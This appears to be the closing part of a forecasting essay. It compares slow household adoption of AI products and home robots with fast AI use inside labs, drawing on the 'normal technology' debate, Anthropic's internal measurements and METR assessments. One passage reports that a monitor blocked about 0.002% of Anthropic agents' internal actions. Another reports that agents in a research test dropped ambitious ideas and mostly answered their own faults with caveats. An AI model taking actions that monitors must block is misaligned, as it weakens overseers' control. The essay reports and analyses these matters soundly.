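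The most useful number in the next few months would be how many paying households have received a NEO. If 1X delivered several thousand by the end of 2027, the early start date would be right, and the forecast could use the actual share of depositors who bought one instead of an assumed share. If it had delivered none by the middle of 2027, the low case would deserve more weight than the middle case.

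A household that starts renting in January 2027 can leave in July, so by early 2028 enough customers should be past their commitment to measure how many stay. If about 97% of renters stayed each month after the commitment ended, close to 60% would remain two years after they started, which would support the middle value for weekly use. If 10% left each month instead, only 15% would remain, and the forecast for weekly use would have to fall by more than half.

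The share of working hours in which operators control the robot would be the best evidence for setting the ceiling, because it shows both what the robot can do and what it costs to run. A figure below 5%, measured across ordinary customers, would justify raising the ceiling to 1% or 2%. An independent repeat of Figure's test, with families living in the homes and choosing the chores, would also support a higher ceiling if the robots succeeded 90% of the time. A lower price would support one too. Musk has long aimed to sell Optimus for less than $20,000. A drop to $8,000 or a rent of $150 a month would bring in many more households than a small discount.

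The first Optimus sales to American families would matter more than any announcement by a smaller company. If Tesla were making even 200,000 robots a year by the end of 2028 and offered them for home use, the high case would become much more likely. If a research firm such as Counterpoint reported homes as a separate use, with a share of 5% or more, that would suggest households had begun to buy robots in significant numbers.

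## What the household record implies for forecasting advanced AI

Even if only about one American household in a thousand has a humanoid robot at the end of 2030, much more capable AI may not take decades to change the world. Staged demonstrations, poor reliability, friction and weak revenue held household products back, but a company that uses AI for its own research may hardly face some of these obstacles.

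### Why AI might spread like electricity

*AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also of Princeton, is the best-known case for a slow transformation. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that invention, innovation and adoption run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns them into products, and adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use one. After that, organizations, laws and habits still have to adapt. In a World Bank talk, Narayanan illustrated the sequence with language models, the AI code editors built on them, and the individuals who now use those editors to make simple apps.

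The early steps also depend on lessons from the later ones. *Lab vs. Life*, a review of the essay on the site Second Thoughts, contrasts AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's cars still did not offer rides on freeways or in snow when the review appeared, after about twenty years of development, because engineers had to test each improvement on real roads.

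Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from reliability. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge that language models are good at retrieving, and much less of a lawyer's daily work. A tool from the medical software company Epic accurately predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. In both cases, as in demonstrations of household products, someone other than the user chose the test.

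Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that releasing a product to hundreds of millions of people is only the beginning of diffusion. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day. In surveys of American doctors, the share asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

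Some of their evidence has not held up. ChatGPT apparently needed a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million, which they saw as a sign that curious early users had run out, but its growth did not stall. Their point about how much people use AI holds up better. They noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

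### Why critics reject the comparison

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, accepts much of this evidence but disputes its implications. It concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035. But it argues that slow adoption by institutions is a fact about the institutions and reveals little about the technology. A change can also be slow and still be unlike any before it.

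The post mainly objects to the reference class. Electricity and computers gave people better tools to carry out their own ideas, while AI can do some of the thinking itself. The method has a real weakness, because a forecaster who always expects the next technology to resemble earlier ones will never predict a bigger change than those in the record. For an AI system that does research, robot vacuums and smart speakers are even worse comparisons than electricity.

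The history of computer chess supports the critics. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 Levy predicted that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, would beat IBM's Deep Blue by six games to none. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. He then argued that a human working with a computer would beat the strongest computer alone, but by about 2013, according to the post, the human added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect people working with AI to stay ahead of AI alone in most fields. They treat chess as an exception because speed is an advantage in chess but not in most real problems. The post's counterexample is predicting the shapes of proteins, where human methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

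Unlike most household chores, proteins and chess have either a definite right answer that a computer can check or a long record of right answers to learn from. AI's success with them is strong evidence against a general limit at human ability, but weaker evidence about jobs in which nobody can quickly tell whether the work is good. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) reduces the whole dispute to whether AI will eventually be able to do everything a person can. If AI lacks a skill, theahura argues, a company can pay people to record themselves doing the job and train the next model on the recordings. Robot makers are already doing roughly this with housework.

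*Lab vs. Life* describes two replies that people who expect rapid change might give. First, AI may adapt itself to an existing job, whereas earlier technologies made employers redesign the job. Second, a few quick adopters may drive slower competitors out of business, so most firms would not need to be persuaded to adopt AI. Neither reply helps much with households, because families that adopt a product slowly are not driven out by those that adopt it quickly.

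### AI that works on AI

*AI 2027*, a scenario that appeared two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, almost entirely avoids the problem of adoption. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Alexander, who graded the researchers' forecasts of AI milestones, helped write it. In the scenario, a laboratory uses AI to do AI research, and the improved AI does the research better. This process, called recursive self-improvement, requires no customers outside the laboratory, and very powerful systems emerge before most of the public has used anything like them.

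Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports Census Bureau data showing that 25.0% of American business establishments use AI. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, and growth has slowed among establishments with fewer than ten employees. An establishment counts whether it uses AI for one newsletter or for most of its work, so the figure measures how many establishments use AI, not how much they use it.

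Businesses also underestimated their own adoption. The 25.0% is 2.3 percentage points above what firms had predicted six months earlier. The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, before firms made that prediction, so the new wording can't explain the gap. Now 28.2% of firms expect to be using AI in another six months. Lichtenberg describes the 28.2% as additional firms, but it presumably includes current users, since otherwise adoption would have fallen far short of the earlier prediction.

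At Anthropic, use of AI in research rose much faster. The company estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI did most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, messages and documents and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part in it on a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

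The 26% comes from a company using its own product to rate its own work, and it doesn't reveal how much faster the research went. A formula called Amdahl's law helps to connect the two. If AI speeds up a share a of the work by a factor k and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a / k).

If AI did 26% of the work a hundred times faster, the whole would go only 1.35 times faster, because the other 74% would take people as long as before. The same speedup on half of the work would about double the overall pace, and on 90% of the work it would raise the pace about ninefold. The last few tasks that AI can't do therefore have a large effect on the overall pace.

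METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied Anthropic's pace of development directly and found it about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). AI leading 26% of the work can't by itself account for that doubling. Under Amdahl's law, the remaining work would also have had to go about one and a half times as fast, whether through AI's help or through more staff and computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain how to interpret it.

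Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tested the hardest part of the work in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). They gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars for computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within a day, often because of poor data, and finished with more than half of their budget unspent.

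Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Companies have since released stronger models, and other evidence suggests that AI judgment is improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice of the next step held up against a human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

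### Which causes carry over

As AI becomes more capable, some of its results become harder to stage. A mathematician can check a proof line by line without trusting whoever produced it, whereas a household can't inspect the robot in a company's video. The LessWrong post cites an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

The problem remains for work without such a check, often because of benchmarks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* argues that benchmarks can overstate or understate what a deployed system can do, because they favor tasks that are easy to specify and grade, and often give the system little time or money. Laboratory staff avoid the problem because they use the models on their own work every day, but outsiders still face it. When Anthropic withholds most of the useful evidence about its own acceleration, outsiders are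 in much the same position as viewers of the 2024 Siri video, although METR at least saw the underlying evidence.

**Reliability.** A robot that drops a third of the glasses is useless, so a company that films ten attempts and shows only the best one misleads its customers. A research system that fails two times in three can still be valuable, because if a computer can easily check each solution, a laboratory can solve a problem by running ten attempts and keeping one that passes.

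Reliability still matters wherever mistakes are serious or hard to notice, so the march of nines applies to surgery, driving, and an AI system that can delete its owner's files. It also matters for open-ended research. The agents in Kapoor and Narayanan's test reviewed their own papers and found many of the faults that experts later found, but they mostly responded by adding caveats. More capable AI reduces this obstacle but doesn't remove it, and how much remains depends more on how easily someone can check and undo the work than on how capable the system is.

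AI that understands ordinary requests and does its own setup removes much of the trouble that stopped people from using Alexa's features, but it does much less to reduce friction between organizations. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) discuss the claim that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases. Even if AI finds drugs faster, clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to test for safety. The paper treats this as a reason to look for faster ways to test drugs.

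A laboratory has little friction of either kind. Its employees are experts with a strong incentive to use the tools, and they can change their own procedures without asking a regulator. That is probably the main reason Claude's share of leading work at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, while the share of Americans with a smart speaker took about five years to grow by the same amount.

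Voice assistants lost money because users paid almost nothing for each request. A laboratory that uses AI to improve its next model doesn't need customers to pay for each request, and it gains even if the model is expensive to run. Lower running costs also help the laboratory, although it may spend the savings on more experiments.

The laboratory still needs money. Lichtenberg reports that companies' AI-related investment will exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, and investors expect customers to pay it back eventually. If households and businesses spent far less than expected, research funding would probably shrink, even if the research was going well. Weak household spending could therefore slow AI development, but the effect would be delayed and uncertain, and businesses and governments can pay instead.

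### What slow household adoption cannot tell a forecaster

Household adoption is a poor measure of what AI can do. While most Alexa owners were still playing music and setting timers, AI systems solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. The small share of ChatGPT users who tried thinking models doesn't show that the models were weak, since a person who wants a recipe doesn't need one. Disappointing sales of home robots are evidence about robots, prices and chores, and hardly bear on how well AI writes software.

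*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) calls the spread of chatbots ordinary, and historians of technology have good reason to do the same. But forecasters should call the adoption ordinary, not the technology. A model might spread through homes in an ordinary way and still change research within a year.

Risk depends even less on the number of users. One person who used AI to help make a dangerous pathogen could cause a catastrophe even if nobody else adopted the product, and accidents inside laboratories can happen without any outside users. According to IT之家, Anthropic's AI agents made more than a billion decisions on its internal systems in August 2026, and an automatic monitor blocked about 0.002% of the actions. That is more than 20,000 actions. Many may have been harmless or false alarms, but none of them would appear in household sales data.

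Narayanan and Kapoor treat their economic and safety arguments as largely separate. The economic argument is that better AI won't overcome the barriers to adoption. The safety argument is that people can keep control of AI through measures such as monitoring and limits on what a system may do. The household record supports the economic argument but has almost no bearing on the safety argument. Slow adoption may even add to some risks, because a hospital that takes years to install new software also takes years to install new defenses.

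### Four dates instead of one

A forecast that "AI will do X by 2030" usually merges four separate claims into one. A forecaster can avoid this by giving each claim its own date and evidence.

The capability date is when some system first does the task at a stated success rate, in conditions its maker didn't choose. Checkable results and outside tests are the best evidence for this date, and company videos are the worst. One early step toward AI doing AI research was reproducing published results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from about 20% on a benchmark of this skill in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. That is evidence about reproducing research, so a forecast about original research needs a separate date.

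The product date is when the intended users can get a version that works for them. Evidence for it includes prices, orders, factory output and the maker's record of meeting its own release dates. Three household AI products reached the public, on average 22 months after an early demonstration, and several others never did. Inside a laboratory this lag can be close to zero, because the staff can use a new model before anyone else.

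The adoption date is when a chosen share of a chosen group uses the product within a set period. For a household product, the best evidence is how quickly comparable products spread, including the ones that failed. A forecast for businesses should define adoption as either any use or a share of working hours, since 40% of adults can be using a product when it is used in 3.5% of working hours.

The effect date is when something people care about changes by a stated amount, such as output per worker, the number of jobs or the time needed to develop a drug. It is often the hardest date to forecast. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs still expects the layoffs, but later. *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that output per worker is rising fast in a few AI-heavy American industries while their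 payrolls shrink. The effect has therefore arrived in some industries but not in most, so one date for the whole economy would be misleading.

| Date | Laundry-folding home robot | Chatbot | AI research at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Early 2026, for simple clothes | 2020, as a language model for developers | 2025 or early 2026, for reproducing published results |
| Product | First deliveries to homes planned for the end of 2026 | November 2022 | Almost at once, for its own staff |
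| Adoption | About one US household in a thousand by the end of 2030, by the forecast above | 45% of working-age Americans by late 2024 | AI led 26% of the work in August 2026 |
| Effect | None yet | Clear in only a few industries by 2026 | Development about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with large uncertainty |

A mistake about when a technology will first work is small compared with the lags that follow for household products, but it can be large for laboratory tools. Suppose a new household machine first works at the end of 2027, takes two years to reach the shops, and then needs twelve more to reach half of homes, about as long as smart speakers took. It would reach half of homes around the end of 2041, or a year sooner if it first worked a year earlier. A laboratory tool that first worked at the end of 2027 might lead a quarter of the relevant work by the middle of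 2028, so a one-year error in the capability date would be longer than all the later lags combined.

AI might shorten the lags by helping to design factories, writing the software that connects a hospital's systems or guiding a firm through reorganizing its work. Anyone who predicts this should say which lag will shrink, by how much and why. An earlier capability date alone doesn't justify shortening the other lags.

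### What would favor each side

Narayanan and Kapoor warn readers against treating each new model as a test of their theory. Because they expect slow effects even with rapid progress in AI, neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is much evidence on its own. This makes their view harder to refute, but they concede in the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In the July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) again defended the framework "unless and until" that happens, and argued that no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

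Research inside the laboratories is therefore the best place to look for evidence. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models. The critics' case would be stronger if outside experts began accepting the agents' papers across many fields without knowing who wrote them, if the measured share of fully autonomous work rose above zero, or if the pace of development doubled again in a year when staff and computing power grew little. If agents kept improving at checkable tasks while experts kept rejecting their open-ended work, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up and the normal-technology view would look stronger.

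Good measurements will be hard to get. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR also warned that research could accelerate a great deal before AI fully automated it, so anyone who waited for full automation would notice the acceleration too late. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access similar to that of its own risk teams. Their reports would be more useful than another estimate by Claude, if Anthropic lets them publish the important parts.

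Outside the laboratories, the lag between a new AI capability and its routine use is more informative than the number of users. The critics' case would be stronger if hospitals, courts or small firms began using a new AI capability routinely within months, or if firms that relied on AI took large market shares from those that didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor's case would be stronger if business use leveled off well below half of establishments, or if productivity gains stayed in the same few industries for several more years while the models kept improving.
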